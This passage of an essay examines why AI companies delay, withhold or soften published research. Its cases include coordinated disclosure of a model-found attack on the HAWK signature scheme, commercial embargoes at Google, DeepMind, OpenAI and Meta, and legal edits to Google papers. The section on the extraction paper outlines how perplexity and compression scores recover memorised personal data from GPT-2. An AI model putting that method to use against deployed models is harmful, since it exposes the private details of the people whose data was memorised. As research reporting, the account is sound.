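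The omitted detail, the width of a network, is of little use to a criminal but of some interest to a competitor, so a process designed to protect users also protected a trade secret. OpenAI's request was reasonable, since the researchers had just taken the information from its servers. Still, it shows how easily commercial information can be withheld along with dangerous information, even when the researchers work for a rival. Companies also can't count on this kind of cooperation, as Google DeepMind reportedly blocked a later paper about a weakness in ChatGPT.

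Microsoft scientists found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders sometimes missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company delayed publication until protective measures were "in place and widely adopted". It also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to disclose. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint.

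Microsoft held back its research until the defence had spread widely among suppliers. This rule works better than a fixed number of days if the owners of the vulnerable systems are slow to fix them, but it is easier to abuse because somebody has to decide how many suppliers count as "widely". The scientists published in October 2025, about two years after they began the project, and left the most sensitive material with an outside biosecurity organisation that vets people who ask for it. Qualified scientists can then check the work without everyone having access to it, and the company doesn't decide who gets access.

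### HAWK, July 2026

The most recent well-documented case involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes now in use. It was one of nine candidates in the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute.

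Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a researcher using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in model usage. For the version called HAWK-512, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The new figure is about four trillion times smaller, but still far more operations than any computer can manage. The attack worked in practice on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for such research.

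The disclosure went as follows:

- In June, Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers, who helped to verify it. At some point before publication it also shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners.
- On 17 July, someone outside Anthropic dated an anonymous draft describing a different and weaker attack on HAWK. A researcher later claimed the draft on NIST's mailing list and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with little human guidance.
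- On 28 July, Anthropic published its full paper with demonstration code, and one of its authors announced the result on the mailing list. Another cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours.
- On 29 July, the designers withdrew HAWK. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), whose company sells cryptographic audits, puts this about 17 hours after the announcement.

NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn. The designers had known about the weakness for weeks, so the withdrawal was less sudden than it looks. They could have restored HAWK's security by roughly doubling the size of its keys, but its main attraction was compact signatures. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said a secure version would be too inefficient to compete.

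This was an easy case for a hazard reviewer. The designers had submitted HAWK so that people would try to break it. No deployed system used it, so the paper and its code were of no use to an attacker. Publication helped defenders a lot, because NIST could drop a weak candidate before anyone depended on it.

The hold was still useful, mainly for checking whether the result was correct, because HAWK's designers were experts in this branch of cryptography and Anthropic's researcher was not. A second result in the same release showed the value of such checking more clearly. It was an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The model found the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

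The HAWK case also offers rare evidence of how long it takes others to rediscover a withheld finding. The hold lasted between four and eight weeks, depending on when in June Anthropic contacted the designers, and the anonymous draft is dated eleven days before it ended. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which presents another improved attack, reached the cryptographers' preprint server on 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days is very little time to write such a paper, so Mureau and Pellet-Mary had probably started before Anthropic published.

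Neither team matched Anthropic's result. All these attacks turn the problem into a search through a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the computation needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. For HAWK-512, an earlier method by Ducas needed up to 513 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385, the anonymous draft reached the same number by another route, and Anthropic reduced it to 257. The rediscovery time for some improved attack on HAWK was therefore a few weeks, but the time for Anthropic's attack is unknown. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked on attacks with one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that in hindsight only one modest step had been missing. If the mean rediscovery time was two months, a six-week hold would have gained about one month.

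AI tools will probably shorten such times further. They move people out of what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, because someone who could once only apply a result can now pay to discover it. A reviewer in 2020 could assume that a hard result would stay rare because few people had the training. That assumption is much weaker when a non-specialist with $100,000 can produce one in a week. It is weaker still once others learn from a published success that the attempt is worth the money.

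Anthropic acknowledged that it would be harder to decide what to do about an attack on a system in wide use. During a hold on publication, everyone with an advance copy would be able to attack a system that others still trusted, and some government agencies collect weaknesses for that purpose. Anthropic did not name the agencies or companies that got early copies of its July results. This hardly mattered with HAWK, but the list of recipients would be one of the most important facts about a hold involving a deployed cipher.

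There is little public evidence that companies withheld papers in 2026 on biological or cyber grounds. Anthropic mentioned further attacks on weakened versions of other ciphers without giving details, saying it had not finished checking them. In biology, Google DeepMind (2026) and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described more than 15 partnerships aimed at preventing misuse of their models and detecting outbreaks, but that work concerns who can use a model and for what, not whether a paper can be published. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because outsiders would not know about dangerous biology research that a company had successfully withheld.

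### Is danger a convenient excuse?

Sceptics object that a company can cite danger whenever it wants to keep a secret, because outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the withheld information. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left technical details out of its GPT-4 report, and readers couldn't tell how much each reason had influenced the decision.

People outside a company may even be the ones who offer safety as an excuse for withholding material. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without the code, which angered many scientists because they could not fully test the results. According to an article in Undark, the journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity was part of the reason, but the article's author could find no explicit statement from DeepMind saying so. DeepMind itself judged that AlphaFold 3 could be released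 safely, though that assessment was about a server on which it could screen requests, which it could not do with downloaded code. But DeepMind gave academics the code and access to the weights about six months later, so a serious biological danger is an unlikely explanation for the delay.

Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing capabilities research is harder to judge. The company's stated reason in 2023 was that it did not want to speed up AI progress. This is a real hazard argument, but an unusual one, because the feared harm comes from the whole field moving too fast and not from any single reader. There is therefore no fix after which a withheld paper could be released. A company that only wanted to keep its best methods from competitors would adopt the same policy. Since both motives lead to withholding the same papers, no one can tell from what Anthropic withholds which motive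 is stronger.

Anthropic's practice in July 2026 was consistent with the policy. In the HAWK and AES release, it published the attacks, the cost and several of the researcher's prompts, and it helped academics build a public test of how well models break ciphers. It did not explain how it had trained a model to do this. The release showed the public what AI could now do, which is valuable for safety. It was also good advertising and gave competitors a reason to try the same thing, an effect that a company worried about speeding up the field has to consider.

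The best reply to the sceptics is that some holds go against the company's own interests. Scientists get credit for being first, and a company that waits may lose it. Anthropic took that risk with HAWK by giving the designers weeks to check the attack while others, including the team behind the July draft, were working on the same problem. If that team had found the stronger attack and announced it immediately, Anthropic would have been confirming someone else's discovery. DeepMind, by contrast, gave up possible sales by releasing its work. It concluded that the first public version of AlphaFold was safe and gave it away, whereas a review that existed only to justify secrecy would have found a danger.

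Lost credit is an imperfect test of sincerity, though. In the table above, a company that holds a result for six months has a 95% chance of losing the credit when the mean rediscovery time is two months, but only a 22% chance when it is 24 months. The risk is highest when others will probably rediscover the result soon, which is also when a hold benefits the public least. A hold does the most good when nobody else is close to the result, but the company then risks losing almost no credit, so an insincere company would be just as willing to impose it.

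In 2019, OpenAI tried a different way to limit the use of safety as an excuse for blocking publication. The universities that studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2 had to send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, and they could not publish without its written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, not because a finding was embarrassing or might help a competitor. But the agreement let OpenAI decide what counted as a safety ground, and its published summary of the agreement mentions no way to appeal.

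## Review for commercial advantage

Large AI companies let their staff publish, even though competitors can read the results, because publishing also benefits the company. It helps with recruitment, since many researchers come from universities and want to keep publishing. It gives the company credit for discoveries, which impresses customers and investors. It can also make a company's tools the standard in the field. Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory developed PyTorch, a free software framework for building neural networks. Researchers all over the world now use it, so Meta's recruits often already know it.

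Outsiders also test a company's releases for free. For example, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it was giving away Evals, a framework for measuring how well language models do particular tasks. Anyone who used it could show OpenAI where GPT-4 failed.

### What the right to publish is worth

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) estimated how much the recruitment benefit saves firms in salaries. Biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that follow a doctorate, often had several job offers at once, so Stern could compare the offers each person received. Firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average. The gap remained when Stern excluded academic jobs, so low university pay alone doesn't explain it.

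The finding depends on comparing offers to the same person. The best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom, so a comparison between different people can hide the discount. But Stern's method can't rule out that firms which allow publishing are nicer places to work in other ways, in which case some of the 25% discount would be due to those qualities.

Stern considered two reasons a firm might let scientists publish. Scientists may have a "taste" for science and accept lower pay to do it, or publishing may be a "ticket of admission" that gets the firm earlier access to other researchers' findings. Only the taste for science explains lower pay, because early access makes a scientist more useful to the firm and should, if anything, raise pay.

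Later evidence suggests that the compensation scientists want for not publishing varies widely. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued papers mainly for getting their next job wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge, and more able scientists wanted more. A ban on publishing would therefore cost a company most when hiring the best scientists. None of those surveyed worked in AI, where pay is much higher, so 25% is only a rough guide.

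*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models publication as a bargain between a researcher and a firm. If the researcher would give up more pay in return for publishing than the firm expects to lose in profit when rivals read the paper, both do better with publication and a salary cut somewhere between the two amounts. If the firm's expected loss is larger, both do better with secrecy and higher pay.

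Suppose a researcher would work for $300,000 a year at a company that allows publishing. At Stern's discount, a secretive company would have to offer $400,000, so b is $100,000 a year, or $50,000 a paper if the researcher writes two a year. Suppose also that one of those papers would help rivals take 0.1% of a product's $10 billion in annual sales. L is then $10 million, 200 times the saving on pay. Most papers would cost the company far less, and for many L is close to zero. Such a company would let staff publish nearly everything, which keeps most of the pay discount, and hold back the few papers that would help rivals substantially.

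Gans and colleagues compared four strategies for handling a discovery: keeping it secret, patenting it, publishing a paper on it, or both patenting and publishing it. They found that patents and papers can support each other, so stronger patent protection may make firms more open. A patent application becomes public anyway, so a paper reveals little more, and the patent limits what rivals may do with what they read.

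Patents work less well in AI than in drug research because copying is harder to detect. A patent owner can buy and analyse a competitor's drug, but may never find out that a competitor is using its training method inside a private data centre. In 2019, Google obtained a US patent on the Transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, and competitors built on the design anyway.

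### Google's papers start to wait for products

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 Google paper by eight researchers, introduced the Transformer. As Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Google used it to build a model called BERT, which it added to its search engine in 2019. OpenAI used the same design for its GPT models. Publishing the design did Google little harm for about five years, because nobody was selling a product that threatened search. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red".

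A few months later Google changed its policy. The Washington Post reported the change in May 2023, and FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* summarises its account. Google would release AI papers only after it had had a chance to use their findings in products. One reason was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google also introduced new evaluation metrics to turn research into products faster. According to Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*, the policy came from Jeff Dean, who had told staff in 2020 that review was about the quality of their papers.

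A rule that holds a finding until a product uses it is clearly commercial, since the hold ends when the company has had its chance to make money. The rule is also awkward for authors, who can plan around a fixed delay but not around a product launch that may slip by a year or that the company may cancel. Read literally, it sets no release date for a finding that no product will ever use, such as a method that failed.

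Google has a fair case for withholding some research. It paid for work that a competitor then used as part of the basis for a very successful product, and a company that can't profit from its research will eventually fund less of it. But Google also reads other companies' papers, so it loses if they all withhold research too.

Suppose that five companies each publish their methods, that each company's papers are worth three units of profit to each of the other four, and that publishing costs a company five units in lost advantage. Each company gains twelve units from reading and loses five from publishing, a net gain of seven. A company that stops publishing while the others continue keeps all twelve. Each company is five units better off if it stops, whatever the others do, but if they all stop, they all gain nothing. The numbers are invented, but incentives like these can spread secrecy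 even if no one thinks it is good for the field. Once the others have stopped, a company that wanted to return to publishing everything would have to do so alone, at a loss.

### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, around the time of Google's change. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained on public and licensed data, then adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. It gave no further details about the model's size, hardware, computing power, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

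OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but kept the model's size secret. Four years earlier, it had published the sizes of all four versions of GPT-2 while holding back the larger models.

One part of the report shows how a company can publish a result without the recipe. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict how well a large model would do before paying to train it. It fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models:

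L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error at predicting text (not the lost profit above), C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately. OpenAI published a chart of this, but scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's computing equals 1. Readers can therefore see that the prediction worked, but not how much computing GPT-4 took. Competitors would have wanted that number because they could have used it to estimate the cost of a similar model.

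The report does not say which of its two reasons for secrecy mattered more, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did. He told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment". In remarks that Fortune (2023) printed two days later, he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". His statements are good evidence that competition mattered more, because he had an incentive to emphasize safety, the more flattering explanation.

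Sutskever expected safety to become a more important reason for withholding research. He told The Verge, in an interview that FOX Business quotes, that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful for that. Safety and competition also overlap as reasons, as they do in Anthropic's policy on capabilities research. Very few organisations could afford to train a model like GPT-4, even with full instructions, and most of those that could were OpenAI's competitors.

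OpenAI wrote that it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The plan is sensible, although OpenAI would still choose the advisers and make the decision.

### DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times published the most detailed account of commercial review at an AI company, which Ars Technica also carried. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish.

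The reported rules and decisions were:

- An embargo of up to six months on papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) that DeepMind considered "strategic". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company did not allow some other papers to appear at all.
- Several approvals for each paper. Authors had to convince a number of different people that it was worth publishing, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* (2025).
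- Reluctance to release results that competitors could use or that made Gemini look worse than rival models. Three former scientists described this, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports.
- At least two blocked papers. One compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4, and the other revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT.

Márquez quotes one current researcher who told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". Another source called being unable to publish "a career killer".

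A six-month embargo may give DeepMind a lead of much less than six months if others are close to the same result, but it can still harm its researchers considerably. The main machine learning conferences have deadlines every few months, so an embargoed paper will usually miss at least one. If another group publishes the same idea in the meantime, the researchers lose the credit, and conference reviewers may reject their paper as not new. Researchers who accepted lower pay because they expected to publish are also worse off unless the company raises their salaries.

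DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, so the dispute is about how far the change went. According to Berkowitz, it replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. It also argued that the new process helped researchers by telling them early which work they could publish. That is a real benefit, because it can save them from spending a year on a paper they can't publish. But some researchers who get an early "no" will never write the paper, so a count of refused papers would miss them.

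The scientists had objected to what happened to a particular kind of paper, so the hundreds of published papers do not refute their complaint. A laboratory can publish hundreds of papers while holding back the ones that would help a competitor, and the bargain between b and L also predicts this.

The two blocked papers are poor examples of protecting commercial secrets. Blocking the finding that Gemini did worse than GPT-4 looks more like reputation management, since customers might learn something from it but competitors could not copy anything. The ChatGPT paper is an even poorer example, because a company concerned only with competition would have been happy to publish a rival's weaknesses. According to ITdaily, DeepMind blocked such work to avoid appearing "hostile".

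DeepMind replied, according to Berkowitz, that it follows responsible disclosure policies, another name for coordinated disclosure. Such a policy explains a delay but not a refusal, and DeepMind researchers were able to publish their 2023 attack on ChatGPT after such a delay. Either the newspaper's source mistook a delay for a block, or DeepMind had some other reason. It may have feared that OpenAI would start publishing Gemini's flaws in return. When two companies keep quiet about each other's weaknesses, both avoid embarrassment, but their users don't learn about the flaws.

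Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era of openness" and that DeepMind would be less likely to release something like AlphaFold under them. She may be right about the general direction, but AlphaFold is a weak example because the reported embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI, and a tool for biologists does little to help a rival build a chatbot. Her company builds AI for working with scientific research, so it has an interest in other people's papers staying free.

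Google's allocation of computing power may limit publication as much as the embargo does. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023, and ITdaily traces the new policy to that merger. Teams working on Gemini products now get more resources than teams doing research. Researchers who can't get enough computing time for an experiment have no paper to submit, so this can reduce publication even if reviewers don't reject anything.

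In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean left Google. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence, but Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Tech Brew's *Google's AI godfathers are logging off* says Google seems more interested in selling Gemini than in advanced research.

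Neither account reports a new publication rule. The reorganisation could still affect how Google applies the existing one, because the person in charge of DeepMind now reports to someone who is also responsible for Gemini's sales. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by then, and a company that is behind has more reason to guard any lead it still has, though it also has less to guard. Kavukcuoglu's record is mixed evidence, since he helped write DeepMind's account of why it gave AlphaFold away.

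The departures from Google offer limited evidence of how much AI researchers still value publishing. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had led the work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of aggressive offers, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in a company before it went public. Anthropic generally does not publish work on making models more capable, so people who join to do that work give up some freedom to publish. For researchers like these, the value of publishing may now be small compared with the money on offer.

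### Meta adds a review and gives away a model

Meta had long been the most open of the large American AI companies. It let people download its Llama models, and its research laboratory, FAIR, published a great deal. By April 2025, Fortune (2025) was calling FAIR "once the crown jewel" and reporting the departure of its head, Joelle Pineau. In a reorganisation later that year, FAIR remained Meta's main research hub, but its job was to develop ideas the company could use in larger models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, now reported to Alexandr Wang, the head of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

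That autumn, Huang and Weinberg's article in the technology news site The Information, *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, reported that FAIR's work would need additional review. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, six people described the change, and some employees felt it limited their scientific freedom. LeCun considered stepping down in September, partly because Meta had appointed someone else as chief scientist of the new division.

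heise's *FAIR* gives a commercial reason for the change. Meta wanted FAIR's scientists to spend more time on products and less on publishing, since other companies could benefit from their papers. A Meta spokesperson denied it, saying "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The denial and the complaints could both be accurate. An extra round of review can slow every paper without stopping one, and a scientist who has to spend most of the week on products will write fewer papers without anyone forbidding it.

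In October 2025, Meta then cut jobs at FAIR and in its product and infrastructure teams, but not at TBD Lab, which trains its next large models, according to R&D World. If FAIR publishes less from now on, it will be hard to tell whether the new review or the smaller staff is responsible.

In June 2026 Meta appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song to run AI research. Hale (2026) reports in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Song wants agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to be "economically valuable". In August Meta announced that it would openly release Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models. The headline of *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (International Business Times, 2026) presents the release as a way to compete with Chinese models.

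Reviewing papers more strictly and giving away a model can serve the same commercial aim. A free model attracts programmers and takes customers from companies that charge for theirs, and the company releasing it doesn't have to reveal how it made the model. Meta, for instance, released Llama without information about the training data, so competitors could download the model but couldn't repeat its training.

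### Did companies publish less?

Company paper counts seem like the obvious way to find out whether all this reduced output. The published figures measure quite different things:

| Company | Papers | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | More than 3,300 | 2018 to 2021 | Research papers on all subjects |
| Google Research | Several hundred | 2019 to spring 2023 | AI studies |
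| OpenAI | 161 | 2016 to spring 2023 | Papers in its online archive |
| Google DeepMind | Hundreds a year | 2025 | DeepMind's own description |
| Meta | 6 | October 2026 | Mathematics papers written with the help of Muse Spark |
| OpenAI | 722 | October 2026 | Mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model |

FOX Business is the source for the second and third rows. OpenAI's 161 papers average about 22 a year, and at that rate the papers it released on a single day in October 2026 equal more than thirty years of output. This increase does not mean OpenAI became correspondingly more open, because a model wrote the manuscripts and they are about mathematics, not how OpenAI builds its models.

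Even consistent yearly counts would be a poor way to detect an embargo. Suppose a laboratory finishes 300 papers a year at a steady pace and starts to hold 30 of each year's papers for six months. In the first year, 15 papers slip into the next year, and the total falls to 285. In the second year, the late 15 appear, another 15 slip, and the total returns to 300, where it stays for as long as the embargo lasts. If the laboratory never published those 30 papers, the total would stay at 270, but a fall of 10% could just as easily come from job cuts.

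Citations are a closer measure of whether important papers are still appearing. DeepMind wrote 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, and only Meta and Google had more impact, according to figures from the company Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. Stanford HAI credited Google with seven of the hundred most-cited publications of 2024, by which time DeepMind was part of Google's main AI operation. A fall like this would be expected if Google had started withholding its best work in 2023. But the two analysts chose and counted papers differently, and more competition from universities could produce the same pattern, so the comparison is only suggestive.

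There is much better evidence that the content of publications changed. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped disclosing basic facts, such as size and training time, about several of their most expensive models. Commercial review would be expected to remove these details. Omitting them doesn't lower the number of papers, because the companies still publish a report on each model.

The research that companies now publish freely tends to show what their models can do. Meta AI Research's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) presents the six papers in the table, which mathematicians wrote over several months using Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2. The papers contain new results that other mathematicians can check, and they are an impressive demonstration of Meta's product. A competitor who reads all six will learn very little about how to build Muse Spark.

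## Review for reputation and legal exposure

Reviewers who want to protect a company's reputation or avoid lawsuits can leave most of a paper unchanged, because the problem is often an adjective, a product name or a sentence about the law. Reuters learned enough about the drafts of three Google papers from 2020 to describe what had changed.

### Google's list of sensitive topics

Internal web pages on the sensitive-topics review, which Google began in June 2020, told researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. These included face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that judges people's feelings) and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Insurance Journal names more of the dozens of subjects on the list:

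- bias in Google's own services, and systems that recommend or personalise web content
- self-driving vehicles, home security, location data, telecoms and insurance
- the oil industry
- China, Iran and Israel
- religion and COVID-19

Google explained the purpose of its review on one of these pages, saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues" more often as technology advances and the outside world grows more complicated. The departments that researchers had to consult match the reputational, regulatory and legal issues much better than the ethical ones.

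There is a reasonable case for Google's list of subjects that required extra review. A lawyer will know that Illinois has a strict law on collecting photographs of faces, while a researcher who trains software on them may not. The list selected papers by subject, so a study praising YouTube's recommendations needed the extra review as much as one criticizing them, though a public relations officer has little reason to tone down praise. Several of the subjects were also part of the business of Google or its parent company, Alphabet, which made home security cameras and self-driving cars.

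It is hard to say how often the review changed anything. Jeff Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three papers below would be about 1.5% of that total if all of them belonged to it, but these are only the cases reporters learned about, so the true share could be much higher.

### Two papers with softer wording

*Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Reuters, 2020) reports that a senior manager made this request about a study of content recommendation software, which chooses what people see next on services like YouTube. The draft included "concerns" that these systems can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and "insufficient diversity of content", and that they can lead to political polarisation. In the published paper, the scientists wrote that the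 systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

Both versions may be true, since engineers can tune a recommendation system either way. But the draft was a warning about harm, while the published sentence describes what a well-designed system could achieve.

The manager had added that a positive tone "doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges", so the request sounds milder than the result. One of the researchers later told reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products, including YouTube. Perhaps another reviewer asked for that, or the authors guessed what would get the paper approved. The published version also did not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

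In the second paper, which is on foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes. In the published version, they wrote that they had used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that part of their method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

The edit was small, because a careful reader can put the two sentences together. Google could fairly argue that the paper was not an evaluation of its translation service. But a plain warning about the tool would help anyone who wanted to reuse the method.

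Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, said that refusing publication on grounds out of line with "high-quality peer review" would create a serious problem of censorship. Her standard is useful for judging edits too. An independent peer reviewer might well have said that the evidence in the recommendation paper didn't support such strong warnings, but seems much less likely to have asked for the word "YouTube" to be removed.

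### What the lawyers changed in the extraction paper

The third case, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), is the best documented, because one of its authors described the edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues. The paper showed that a language model can repeat passages of its training text word for word. The researchers attacked GPT-2, whose training text came from public web pages, but their attack would also apply to a model trained on private messages.

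They first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of roughly 200 words each. To find the copied ones, they started with perplexity, a measure of how much a passage surprises the model:

P = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passage, and f is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. A memorised passage has low perplexity because the model predicts every token well, but so does a passage that repeats "I love you" over and over. The researchers therefore compared perplexity with a second measure, such as how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the passage. If a passage had low perplexity but compressed poorly, it was probably in GPT-2's training data.

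The researchers picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them online and confirmed matches with OpenAI, which had the training data. They found 604 copied passages, including one that contained a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. In another test, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every web link that had appeared at least 33 times in one training document, while the smallest reproduced none. Larger models memorised more, which was a problem for companies building ever larger ones.

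Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher and the paper's first author, sent his email on 8 February 2021. BusinessLIVE reports that he called the company lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". He wrote that when academics call something worrying and a lawyer makes them change it to sound nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in".

The draft from before the review is not public. The first version on arXiv, dated 14 December 2020, shows what was left after it:

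| Edit described in Carlini's email | First arXiv version |
|---|---|
| Change "concerns" to "considerations" | One heading is "Ethical Considerations", but the text below it still mentions "ethical concerns" |
| Change "dangers" to "risks" | One heading refers to "Risks", but the conclusion still mentions "the dangers of memorization" |
| Delete references to Google technology | Gmail's autocomplete is still there, as an example of a model trained on private messages |
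| Delete the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content | The discussion of risks covers secrecy and the use of data out of context, but not copyright |
| Delete "breach" and "sensitive" | "Sensitive" still appears several times; extracting Gmail data "would break data confidentiality" |

The lawyers clearly either did not ask for wording changes throughout the paper or did not get them. They may have objected only to certain passages, or the authors may have won some of the arguments during the review, which took more than 100 emails. The Gmail example is the most surprising one to remain, since it names a Google product in the discussion of what could go wrong.

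The abstract, which far more people read, later changed again. In December 2020, it introduced the finding about larger models with "For example, we find". In the June 2021 version, the same sentence begins with "Worryingly", a word that had already appeared near the end of the December version. Carlini had complained in February about lawyers changing this kind of language, so the authors were probably restoring their own wording.

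Google disputed that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no issue with the topics, but had found some legal terms used inaccurately and so had edited the paper thoroughly. This explanation is plausible for "breach" and "sensitive", which have particular meanings in data protection law. It doesn't account for the changes to "concerns" and "dangers", which are ordinary English words, or the removal of references to Google's products. It partly covers the copyright edit, because lawyers are the right people to judge whether a model's output infringes copyright, but the researchers could check for themselves whether the model had reproduced a copyrighted page.

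Four of the co-authors, none of them at Google, wrote about the legal questions separately in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021). They reported that GPT-2 had produced 264 lines of the Bitcoin software with six small errors, and that GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-2, had reproduced about 240 words of a Harry Potter novel before making a mistake. They argued that memorising personal data probably fell short of the "appropriate security" that European privacy law requires. They also asked whether a company would have to retrain a model after someone demanded the deletion of their data.

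The four first published this article on a Berkeley blog on 20 December 2020, according to OpenMined's *Scrambling Memorized Info in GPT-2*. That was six days after the paper appeared and five days after Google published its own summary, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020). Close followers of the research could therefore read about the copyright problem within a week, though not in the paper that later researchers would cite.

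A trace of the argument survived in the paper. In the introduction, Carlini and colleagues quote and reject a statement of the "prevailing wisdom" that models copy very little of any given work. Wallace and colleagues identify the source of the quote as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which had argued to the US patent office that training on copyrighted works should count as fair use. OpenAI had made a similar argument. The paper thus contradicts a factual claim from a copyright debate, but a reader would have to look up the reference to notice the connection.

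Google's lawyers had good reason to expect that such research would end up in court. By 2025, both sides in copyright suits were citing the memorisation papers. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) describes one court that found a later paper unpersuasive as evidence against the programming tool GitHub Copilot. Another court declined to throw out artists' claims on the basis of a study of image generators. A company that trains models on web text takes a real risk when its own staff write that such models break the law.

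Carlini's article also partly supports Google's side. He explains that the papers were about privacy, and that he never looked for novels or paintings because an attacker wants credit card numbers. On that view, removing the copyright passage left the paper's main point intact. But lawyers still cited the work, and some people wrongly took the roughly 600 copied passages as evidence that models memorise little, although the researchers had checked only 1,800 candidates. A clear discussion of copyright in the original paper might have prevented some of this confusion.

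Dean admitted at the February 2021 staff meeting that the sensitive-topics review was confusing. He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani to clarify the rules, and at the same meeting Ghahramani said of research critical of Google, "We need to be comfortable with that discomfort." About a year later, Ghahramani defended Google's refusal to publish a paper that criticised some of its most celebrated research.

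### The chip-design dispute

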